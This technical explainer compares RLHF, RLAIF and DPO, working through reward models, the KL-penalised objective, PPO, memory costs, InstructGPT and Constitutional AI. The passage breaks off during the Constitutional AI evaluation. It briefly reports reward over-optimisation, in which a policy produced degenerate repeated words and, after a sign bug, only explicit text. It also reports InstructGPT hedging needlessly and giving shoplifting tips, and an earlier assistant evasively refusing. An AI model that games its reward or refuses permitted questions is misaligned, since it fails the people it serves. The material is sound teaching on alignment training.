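# RLHF, RLAIF and DPO compared: the models each one needs and how each one optimises

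## The parts and the objective that RLHF, RLAIF and DPO share

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are methods for training a language model on judgements that one answer is better than another. Developers use them after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. After pretraining alone, a model only continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it might add questions about Germany and Italy, as Lambert (2026) illustrates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Preference training is one of the later stages that turn such a model into an assistant. It suits qualities like tone, tact or helpfulness, which are hard to define with a rule but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers.

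RLHF gets its judgements from people, and RLAIF gets them from another model. DPO is an alternative to reinforcement learning for adjusting the model once those judgements exist, and developers can use it with judgements from either source.

Everyday usage is looser still. Lambert writes that RLHF "colloquially has become synonymous with multiple overlapping approaches", and some writers use the name for all preference training. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) keep the terms apart and class DPO as "not RL in its basic form", though they also observe that software first named after RLHF now runs many other kinds of training. A comparison needs the narrow senses, in which RLHF means reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to human preferences. RLAIF means the same but with labels or scores from a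 model, often a judge model, which is a language model instructed to compare or score responses. DPO means fitting the language model directly to the preferences with a classification loss. Some recent systems also take rewards from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, which involves no preferences.

The basic method of RLHF predates its use in chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without giving them the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a reward network to those choices and trained the agent on the reward it predicted. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and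 colleagues (2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. Some of this preference was due to length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their preference scores by about 5%.

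### The policy and its starting point

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. The product of the drawn tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole response y given the prompt x, written π(y|x).

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps a situation to a probability distribution over actions. Here the language model is the policy, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. This is a simplified form of reinforcement learning. A game-playing agent acts, sees a new state and acts again, but in the standard set-up for language models, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one response make up a complete episode, and the model receives one reward for the whole response.

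Preference training normally begins from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains it to imitate example responses. SFT teaches the model to answer a prompt instead of continuing it, but good examples are expensive, and politeness and harmlessness often have no single correct response to copy, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Stiennon and colleagues also objected that training on examples does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from harmless choices between synonyms, and that it pushes the model to imitate the poor examples along with the good ones.

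### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. Comparisons avoid most of the inconsistency of scores, although a score would seem to give more information per label. When Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10, two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing output. Comparisons are still noisy. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons.

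Turning such labels into a reward takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward r(x, y) and makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a chance of one half, and the chance climbs towards 1 as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

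One prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C, is enough to work through all three methods by hand. The SFT model produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best response is the least likely. The reward gap between C and A is 2, so the chance that C beats A in a comparison is σ(2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.881. About one in eight labels for that pair will therefore favour A, even though it is the worst response and C is the best. For C against B, or B against A, the gap is 1 and the chance that the better response wins is 0.731.

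The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to all three rewards leaves every one of these probabilities unchanged, so comparison data cannot determine the zero point. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting their rewards so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

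The model simplifies preferences by putting all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent people who on balance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two responses' scores grows. Christiano and colleagues doubted that, and assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random. With their correction, the 0.881 above would fall to 0.843.

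The reward model is the network that estimates r. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a complete response. They then train it to minimise

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

averaged over the preference pairs. This is ordinary classification: the loss is small when the preferred response gets a much higher score, and large when the order is wrong. A reward model that scores A and C equally has a loss of 0.693 on a pair in which C won, and one with the right gap of 2 has a loss of 0.127.

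Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to have the policy and the reward model share one network, which would save memory, but gave up. They had at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward and 2 million training episodes for the policy, and with that imbalance they could not get the network to perform well on both tasks without overfitting the reward.

### The objective

With a reward in hand, the obvious next step is to make high-reward responses more likely. The objective that the three methods share adds a brake:

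maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(policy ‖ reference)

The expectation E is taken over prompts from a dataset and responses from the policy. The reference model is a copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model, and normally stays frozen while the policy changes. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is the reference model's probability. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

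In the A, B, C example with β = 1, the policy starts out equal to the reference model, so the penalty is zero and the objective is the average reward, 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. If training swaps the probabilities of A and C, so that C comes up half the time, the average reward rises to 1.3 and the penalty to 0.275, which gives an objective of 1.025. A policy that always answers C gets the full reward of 2, but its penalty is ln 5 = 1.609, so the objective is 0.391, lower than before training. With β = 0.1 the same policy would score 1.839, so whether always giving the best answer is a good policy depends heavily on β.

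The reward term moves the policy away from the SFT model. Without the penalty, the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring responses. It can also produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable. This second failure leads to over-optimisation, in which further training raises the measured reward while true quality falls.

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from novels with positive sentiment, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. One sample they printed from a model trained without the penalty reads "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier presumably gave happy words high scores, and the objective didn't reward writing in sentences.

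A bug in the same project showed how separate the reward and the KL penalty are. A code change flipped the signs of both in a way that made the model seek negative sentiment while still keeping to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced only fluent text of that kind, whatever the opening passage. The penalty kept the policy close to plausible language regardless of whether the reward favoured good or bad text.

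There is no standard value for β. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For their style tasks, they adjusted it during training to keep the divergence near a chosen target. Developers often fold the penalty into the reward, so the reward for a response becomes r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the penalty can be applied at each token, while the reward model's score usually comes only at the end of the response, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

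### Why sampling gets in the way

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Software computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. This is straightforward in SFT because the target tokens are fixed and their probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters.

The reward, by contrast, depends on the parameters only through the sampled tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.31 usually leaves the sampled token the same, and otherwise changes it to a different token. No gradient can therefore pass from the score back through the sampling step. For this reason, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the objective as not differentiable.

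The average reward over all possible responses does have a slope. In the example, that average is the probability of B plus twice the probability of C, which is easy to differentiate. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10^112 possible continuations of the 24-token length that Ziegler and colleagues used, too many for any computer to add up.

Reinforcement learning estimates the gradient of the objective from samples. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the update raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its score. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and the policy has to keep generating new responses throughout training.

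Raw rewards are a poor guide to how good a response was. In the example, A has a reward of 0, so sampling it produces no update, even though the policy would do better by giving it less often. The advantage is more useful because it measures how much better a sampled response or token did than expected. At the start the expected reward is 0.7, so the advantages are −0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.3 for C. Updates that use these advantages make A less likely and B and C more likely. The average update direction is the same as with raw rewards, but the updates are less noisy.

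The value model, also called the critic, predicts the expected reward from the prompt and the response so far. The reward model scores a finished response, whereas the value model makes a prediction at every token, and the correct prediction changes during training as the policy changes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in early RLHF work on language models, trains a value model alongside the policy. Stiennon and colleagues initialised their value model with the reward model's parameters and kept it separate from the policy, because early updates to a shared network could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining.

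PPO trains online, meaning on responses sampled from the current policy. DPO in its original form trains offline, on a fixed dataset. It uses the objective's exact mathematical solution to avoid both sampling from the policy during training and using a separate reward model.

### What each model costs in memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. The usual accounting comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019). With 16-bit arithmetic and Adam, a widely used optimiser, each trained parameter needs 16 bytes. Its value and gradient take 2 bytes each, and the optimiser's 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages of its gradients take 4 bytes each. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes per parameter for the value. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this convention.

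By this rule, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB if it is being trained and 14 GB if it is frozen. The table applies the rule to the four models that PPO uses, assuming they are all the same size, as they were for Stiennon and colleagues.

| Model | Job | While the policy trains | Memory at 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates responses | Trained | 112 GB |
| Value model | Predicts the reward to expect from a partial response | Trained | 112 GB |
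| Reward model | Scores a complete response | Frozen | 14 GB |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen | 14 GB |

The reward model appears as frozen because its own training is over by then. While that training lasts, it too costs 112 GB.

These figures are minimums, because they leave out the working memory for generating text and the activations, which are intermediate results that the software stores in order to compute gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues put the activations at about 60 GB for a GPT-2 of only 1.5 billion parameters, on batches of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens, or about 8 GB if the software recomputes most of them when needed. *Efficient RLHF* (2023), which counts memory differently and includes some of these extras, estimated that PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model would need about 220 GB per GPU, on cards that hold 80 GB.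 According to Besta and colleagues, a value model also doubles the computation needed for training, while most of the elapsed time goes into the policy's token-by-token generation.

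## InstructGPT: reinforcement learning on a reward model from human labels

InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI trained from GPT-3 in 2022 to follow users' instructions. Training used all four models: the policy, reference model, reward model and value model. In its ChatGPT announcement, quoted by Lambert, OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT using "the same methods as InstructGPT", with slight differences in data collection.

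*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline, which runs from SFT to a reward model to PPO. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

### Demonstrations and rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them with a screening test. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the contractors wrote example responses to 12,725 training prompts. Of these prompts, 1,430 came from customers and the rest came from the contractors. The contractors' share is large partly because the researchers made several prompts from a single instruction by varying the examples attached to it.

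For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts, about 80% of them from customers. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. This is a cheap way to get pairs, but each response appears in K−1 of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their loss:

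loss = −[1 / (K(K−1)/2)] × Σ log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The sum runs over the pairs in one ranking, and training minimises its average over prompts. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, weighted so that long rankings don't dominate. The network scores each response once and reuses the score in every pair that includes it, which saves computation.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model could predict the choices of labellers whose data it had not been trained on. They split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model predicted the choices of labellers in the fifth group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers in its training groups. Two labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

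The last stage used 31,144 customer prompts with no human labels at all, since the reward model could score whatever the policy wrote. These are the models that took part:

| Model | Parameters | Starting point | During PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1.3, 6 or 175 billion | GPT-3 after SFT | Trained |
| Reference model | Same as the policy | Same as the policy | Frozen |
| Reward model | 6 billion | GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks | Frozen |
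| Value model | 6 billion | The reward model | Trained |

OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable. The value model would also have had to be just as large, because it starts as a copy of the reward model.

### One PPO step

*ReaL* (2024) counts six calls on four models in one iteration. The policy generates responses, which the reward, reference and value models each process. The software then updates the policy and the value model. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses in batches of 512, which makes 500 iterations and about eight responses per prompt.

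At the start of the iteration, the policy samples a response y to each prompt x, one token at a time, and the software stores the probability of each sampled token. π_old denotes the policy at this point, before it is updated.

The reward model scores the complete response, and the reference model supplies its own probability for each token. Each token then gets a reward that includes its share of the KL penalty:

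r_t = −β log[π_old(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)], plus r(x, y) if t is the last token

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the part of the response before it. The per-token rewards add up to the penalised reward, which is the score minus the KL penalty for the whole response. OpenAI set β to 0.02. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers rated models poorly when β was 0 or 2, and highest when it was about 0.01 to 0.02.

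Next come the advantages. The value model outputs V_t, its prediction just before token t of all the reward still to come. Comparing two neighbouring predictions shows how the outlook changed when the policy chose that token:

δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

After the last token, the next prediction counts as zero. Using δ_t alone as the advantage would rest everything on the value model's predictions, which may be wrong. Using the rewards that actually followed avoids this problem, but then the luck of every later token enters the estimate. PPO normally blends the two with generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

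A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

With λ = 0, the advantage is δ_t. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the advantage is the sum of the remaining rewards minus V_t. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for λ in language models. In robotics and games, the formula usually also discounts distant rewards, but InstructGPT applied no discount.

The policy update comes last, and it uses the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability at sampling time:

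ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

maximise the average over tokens of min[ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t]

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which was 0.8 to 1.2 for InstructGPT. The ratio is necessary because OpenAI split each batch into eight minibatches of 64 responses and took a gradient step on each. After the first step, the policy differs from π_old, which generated the remaining responses, and the ratio corrects for the difference.

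Gradient steps raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage until its ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the token contributes no further gradient. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8. If the probability has moved the wrong way, for instance if a token with a positive advantage has become less likely, the minimum is the unclipped term and the gradient still pushes the probability back. Updates for other tokens can carry a probability past either boundary, so the clip isn't a hard limit.

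The experiments in the original PPO paper show why it matters to limit how far each update moves the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested variants of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy ended up far worse than random. Replacing the clip with a penalty on the KL divergence from π_old gave an average of at most 0.74. These policies were tiny networks controlling simulated bodies, so the exact scores are weak evidence about language models.

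RLHF with PPO therefore restrains the policy in two ways. The clip limits how far one batch can move the policy, and the β penalty limits the policy's total distance from the SFT model. Without the β penalty, many small, clipped updates could still carry the policy far from the SFT model.

The value model learns alongside the policy. Its loss is the squared difference between V_t and a target, usually A_t plus the value predicted at sampling time.

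### The example with three responses

In the example with responses A, B and C, the advantages at the start are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. With ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise C's probability ends when it has risen from 0.2 to 0.24, and the incentive to lower A's ends when it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. The next batch starts from the new probabilities. If each batch raised C's probability by the full 20%, C would need seven batches to reach 0.6.

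Suppose that after some training the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6, and that β = 1. C is now three times as likely as under the reference model, so its penalised reward is 2 − ln 3 = 0.90. The other two have become less likely than under the reference model, which raises their penalised rewards:

| Response | Reference probability | Policy probability | Reward | Penalised reward | Advantage |
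|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.90 | −0.12 |

C is still the best response, but its advantage is now negative, so the next update makes it slightly less likely. With OpenAI's β of 0.02, C's penalised reward would have been 1.98, and the updates would have kept making C more likely.

The expected penalised reward has meanwhile risen from 0.70 to 1.02, and the value model's prediction has to rise with it. If the model still predicted 0.70, C's advantage would be 0.20, and a batch that happened to contain many Cs would push the policy the wrong way. Over many samples the error cancels, because A and B would get inflated advantages too. An out-of-date value model like this makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction.

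### Each token as an action, or the whole response

Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", which in reinforcement learning means a problem with a single action, here the whole response. But their version of PPO computes rewards, values and advantages for each token, so in effect it treats each token as an action chosen in light of the tokens before it. Lambert notes that both framings are in use. Algorithms that treat the whole response as one action calculate a single advantage for it and apply that advantage to every token.

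To see the difference, suppose A and C are each two tokens long and begin with the same token, while B is a single, different token. At the start of training, the shared first token has probability 0.7, the sum of A's 0.5 and C's 0.2. After that token, the expected reward is (0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 2) / 0.7 = 0.57. When the policy samples C, the response-level framing gives both tokens an advantage of 1.3. The token-level framing with λ = 0 and an accurate value model gives the first token 0.57 − 0.70 = −0.13 and the second 2 − 0.57 = 1.43. The first token's advantage is slightly negative because it usually leads to A, and the second token gets the credit because it makes the response C.

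This finer attribution requires numbers like the 0.57, which the value model supplies. The token-level framing therefore requires a second trained network, with its own gradients, optimiser state and learning rate. This network also has a harder task than the reward model it starts from, because it must score partial responses, while the reward model was trained only on complete ones. Lambert writes that research has yet to establish best practices for training a value model from a language model.

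The value model's accuracy matters more in longer responses. With λ = 0.95, the two tokens of C would get advantages of 1.23 and 1.43, close to the response-level answer. But a surprise 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, in a token's advantage. In a long response, the final score therefore affects the early tokens' advantages almost entirely through the value model's predictions. If those predictions are poor, the updates for the early tokens can be wrong on average as well as noisy.

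Treating the whole response as a single action requires only one baseline per response, such as the average score of several responses to the same prompt. GRPO, a later algorithm, uses this average instead of a value model.

### Memory, time and stability

If each trained parameter takes 16 bytes of memory and each frozen one takes 2, then two trained and two frozen models of 7 billion parameters each need 252 GB in total, 2.25 times as much as training the policy alone.

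OpenAI's small reward and value models saved a lot of memory when the policy was largest. By the same rule, the 175-billion-parameter policy and its reference model need 3,150 GB, and the two 6-billion-parameter models add only 108 GB. With all four at 175 billion parameters, the total would have been 6,300 GB. With the smallest policy, at 1.3 billion parameters, the value model needs 96 GB and the policy about 21 GB.

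Generating responses takes most of the training time. A model can read a finished response of 500 tokens in one pass, but writing it takes 500 passes in sequence because each token depends on those before it. Besta and colleagues attribute the bottleneck to this dependence, which scoring and training don't share. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training framework, reports that generation took 80% of PPO training time for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHFSpec*, put the share at more than 68.4%. For reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where responses are longer, the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements from roughly 70% to over 90%.

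A few long responses make this worse, since the update has to wait for the slowest one. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports a run with Llama 3.1 8B in which 99% of the responses in a step were complete within 30 seconds and the last one took about 123. Generation also uses the hardware poorly. *OPPO* (2025) reports GPU utilisation below 40%.

Engineers shorten the wait in several ways. RLHFSpec uses a small draft model to propose several tokens, which the policy checks in a single pass without changing the distribution of responses. Many systems instead run generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs, so the policy trains on responses from a slightly older version of itself. In the *OPPO* experiments, however, letting the data fall five steps behind slowed learning and lowered the quality of the final model. Lambert explains that generation software and training software can also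 assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. Many frameworks correct for this with another probability ratio, capped so that rare extreme values don't dominate the update.

The loop is also harder to keep stable than ordinary training. The gradient estimates are noisy, and the training data and the value model's target both shift with every update. The reward model stays fixed while the policy drifts away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Most of OpenAI's comparisons were between outputs of SFT models, and only some included outputs of PPO models. Ouyang and colleagues say developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy and training a new reward model, but this means paying for more labels.

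OpenAI found that changing the reward model's learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, by up to 50% made little difference. For PPO, the researchers tried rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ on the two smaller policies. Without an additional loss on pretraining text, every run above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

The whole process still took far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that, at 175 billion parameters, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10^15 operations per second. Reinforcement learning therefore used about 12 times as much computation as SFT and under 2% as much as pretraining.

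### What labellers preferred

In the main test, labellers judged responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's response 85 ± 3% of the time, or 71 ± 4% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions.

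GPT-3 is a weak baseline because nobody had trained it to follow instructions. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model is a better way to judge what the reward model and PPO contributed. InstructGPT won that comparison 73.4 ± 2% of the time, so imitation had left considerable room for improvement.

Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the main judges, who were largely the people whose rankings had trained the reward model. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues tested these because the main prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

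### PPO-ptx and the lost benchmark skills

Training on preferences also damaged abilities that the preferences did not cover. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public benchmarks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO | After PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
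| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx, in the last column, is OpenAI's remedy, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained with it. It adds a pretraining term to the objective:

maximise E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

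where z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data and γ, which OpenAI set to 27.8, is the weight of the new term. While the policy learns to raise its reward, it also keeps practising the prediction of ordinary text. For every response in the reinforcement learning stage, the policy trained on eight pretraining examples, and this doubled the training time. The extra term recovered most of the lost skill and had little effect on labellers' preferences. It also made training less sensitive to the learning rate.

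Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler fix of strengthening the KL penalty, since the reference model still had most of these skills. They tested it on the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, the policy did not fully recover on SQuADv2 and DROP, and its reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on the policy's responses to customer prompts. It does not directly constrain how the policy handles a French sentence or a reading-comprehension passage, whereas the pretraining text covers a much wider range.

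### What the labels passed on

PPO makes outputs that the reward model scores highly more likely, so the labellers' instructions and habits affect how the trained model behaves. InstructGPT often hedged, even on questions with a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers favoured such answers because they were instructed to reward humility, and that the reward model learned this preference.

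OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data. The final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but the policy had already learned from the earlier labels. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the 175-billion-parameter model gave practical tips. The researchers considered training it to refuse such requests but left that for later work. They also note that, to save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so the data could not show where labellers disagreed.

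## Constitutional AI: preference labels from a model

Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022. The method trains an assistant to avoid harm by following a short list of written principles, without human labels identifying harmful answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) calls the method's second stage "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF.

InstructGPT had given tips on shoplifting, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant was too evasive. Its crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, and the assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. Correcting either fault with human labels would have meant collecting new labels.

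### The supervised stage: criticism and revision

The method starts from a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF on helpfulness labels alone, so the model also follows harmful instructions. The researchers give it a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, then ask it to criticise that answer and rewrite it in light of the criticism. At this stage, a principle is a request for criticism paired with a request for revision. The researchers wrote 16 principles, and the software picks one at random for each of four rounds of criticism and revision.

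One published example uses a question about stealing from a grocery store that InstructGPT had also answered. The model's first answer recommended stealing during busy hours and taking small items such as candy. The first revision called theft unethical and suggested food banks. The second critique described this answer as "perfect", and the third recommended sterner language. The fourth, apparently prompted by a principle about young children, was that mentioning illegality might be too intense for them, so the last revision dropped the legal warning.

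Bai and colleagues found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones changed little. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique made no noticeable difference.

The researchers ran this process on 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting SFT model.

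The supervised stage matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. In the example with responses A, B and C, the best response, C, starts with a probability of 0.2. If it started at 0.002, a batch of 512 responses would contain about one C. Supervised training on revisions makes good answers common enough for the next stage to reinforce.

### From choice probabilities to a reward

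In the reinforcement learning stage, the SFT model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model, normally a pretrained model with no preference training, acts as the labeller. Its input is a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one principle and the two answers as options. This stage also has 16 principles, again drawn at random. Under one of them, the labeller chooses the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

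The software reads off the probability that the labeller assigns to each option and rescales the two numbers to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, for example, become 0.75 and 0.25. These are soft labels, whereas a person who picks a winner gives a hard label of 1 and 0. For a soft label p in favour of the first answer, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

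where Δ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. With p = 1, this is the loss used for human labels, and widening the gap always lowers it. With a soft label, the loss is lowest at Δ = log(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.10 for p = 0.75. Close calls therefore produce small differences in reward.

Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 75% were right about 75% of the time.

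Constitutional AI also tests having the labeller reason step by step before choosing, using the helpful RLHF model because it wrote better reasoning. This made larger models more accurate, but the reasoning usually ends by naming a winner, so the probability of that option is then close to 1 even when the choice is doubtful. A label of 0.99 trains the reward model towards a gap of 4.6 between the two responses' rewards, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses.

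Constitutional AI addressed this by clamping the probabilities, replacing any value outside a set range with the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly and 40% to 60% helped more, so the paper's main results use the narrower range. A label of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of only 0.41 between the two responses' reward scores. Since almost all the original values were near 0 or 1, clamping kept the labeller's choice but discarded its confidence. In effect, this is the same as assuming that the labeller answers at random 80% of the time, whereas Christiano and colleagues had assumed 10% for people.

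Averaging the probabilities from several sampled chains of reasoning would also give soft labels, but each label would take several times as much computation.

### What Anthropic replaced and what it kept

| Part | Anthropic's helpful and harmless RLHF model | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness labels | Crowdworkers | A model applying written principles |
| Helpfulness labels | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers |
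| Starting policy | Pretrained model | Model fine-tuned on revisions |
| Reward model | Trained on human labels | Trained on human and AI labels |
| Reference model and optimiser | Standard RLHF | Standard RLHF |

Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, so 57% of its labels came from a model. It gives a single score for both qualities. They write that once the labels exist, the remaining pipeline is "exactly the same as RLHF".

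Constitutional AI reduces human labelling but doesn't change the memory PPO needs, because PPO still uses all four of its models. The labeller is an additional model, but it is frozen and can finish labelling before reinforcement learning begins.

Besides labelling helpfulness, people wrote the principles, many of the prompts and the worked examples that showed the models what to do. Their helpfulness labels were used in training both the model that wrote the revisions and the final reward model.

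### The comparison with human labels

Bai and colleagues compared models trained with Constitutional AI to two kinds of RLHF model, one trained on human labels for helpfulness only and the other on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers conversed with two models at once and chose the better answer at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots of models at different points in training. The researchers calculated Elo scores from these choices.

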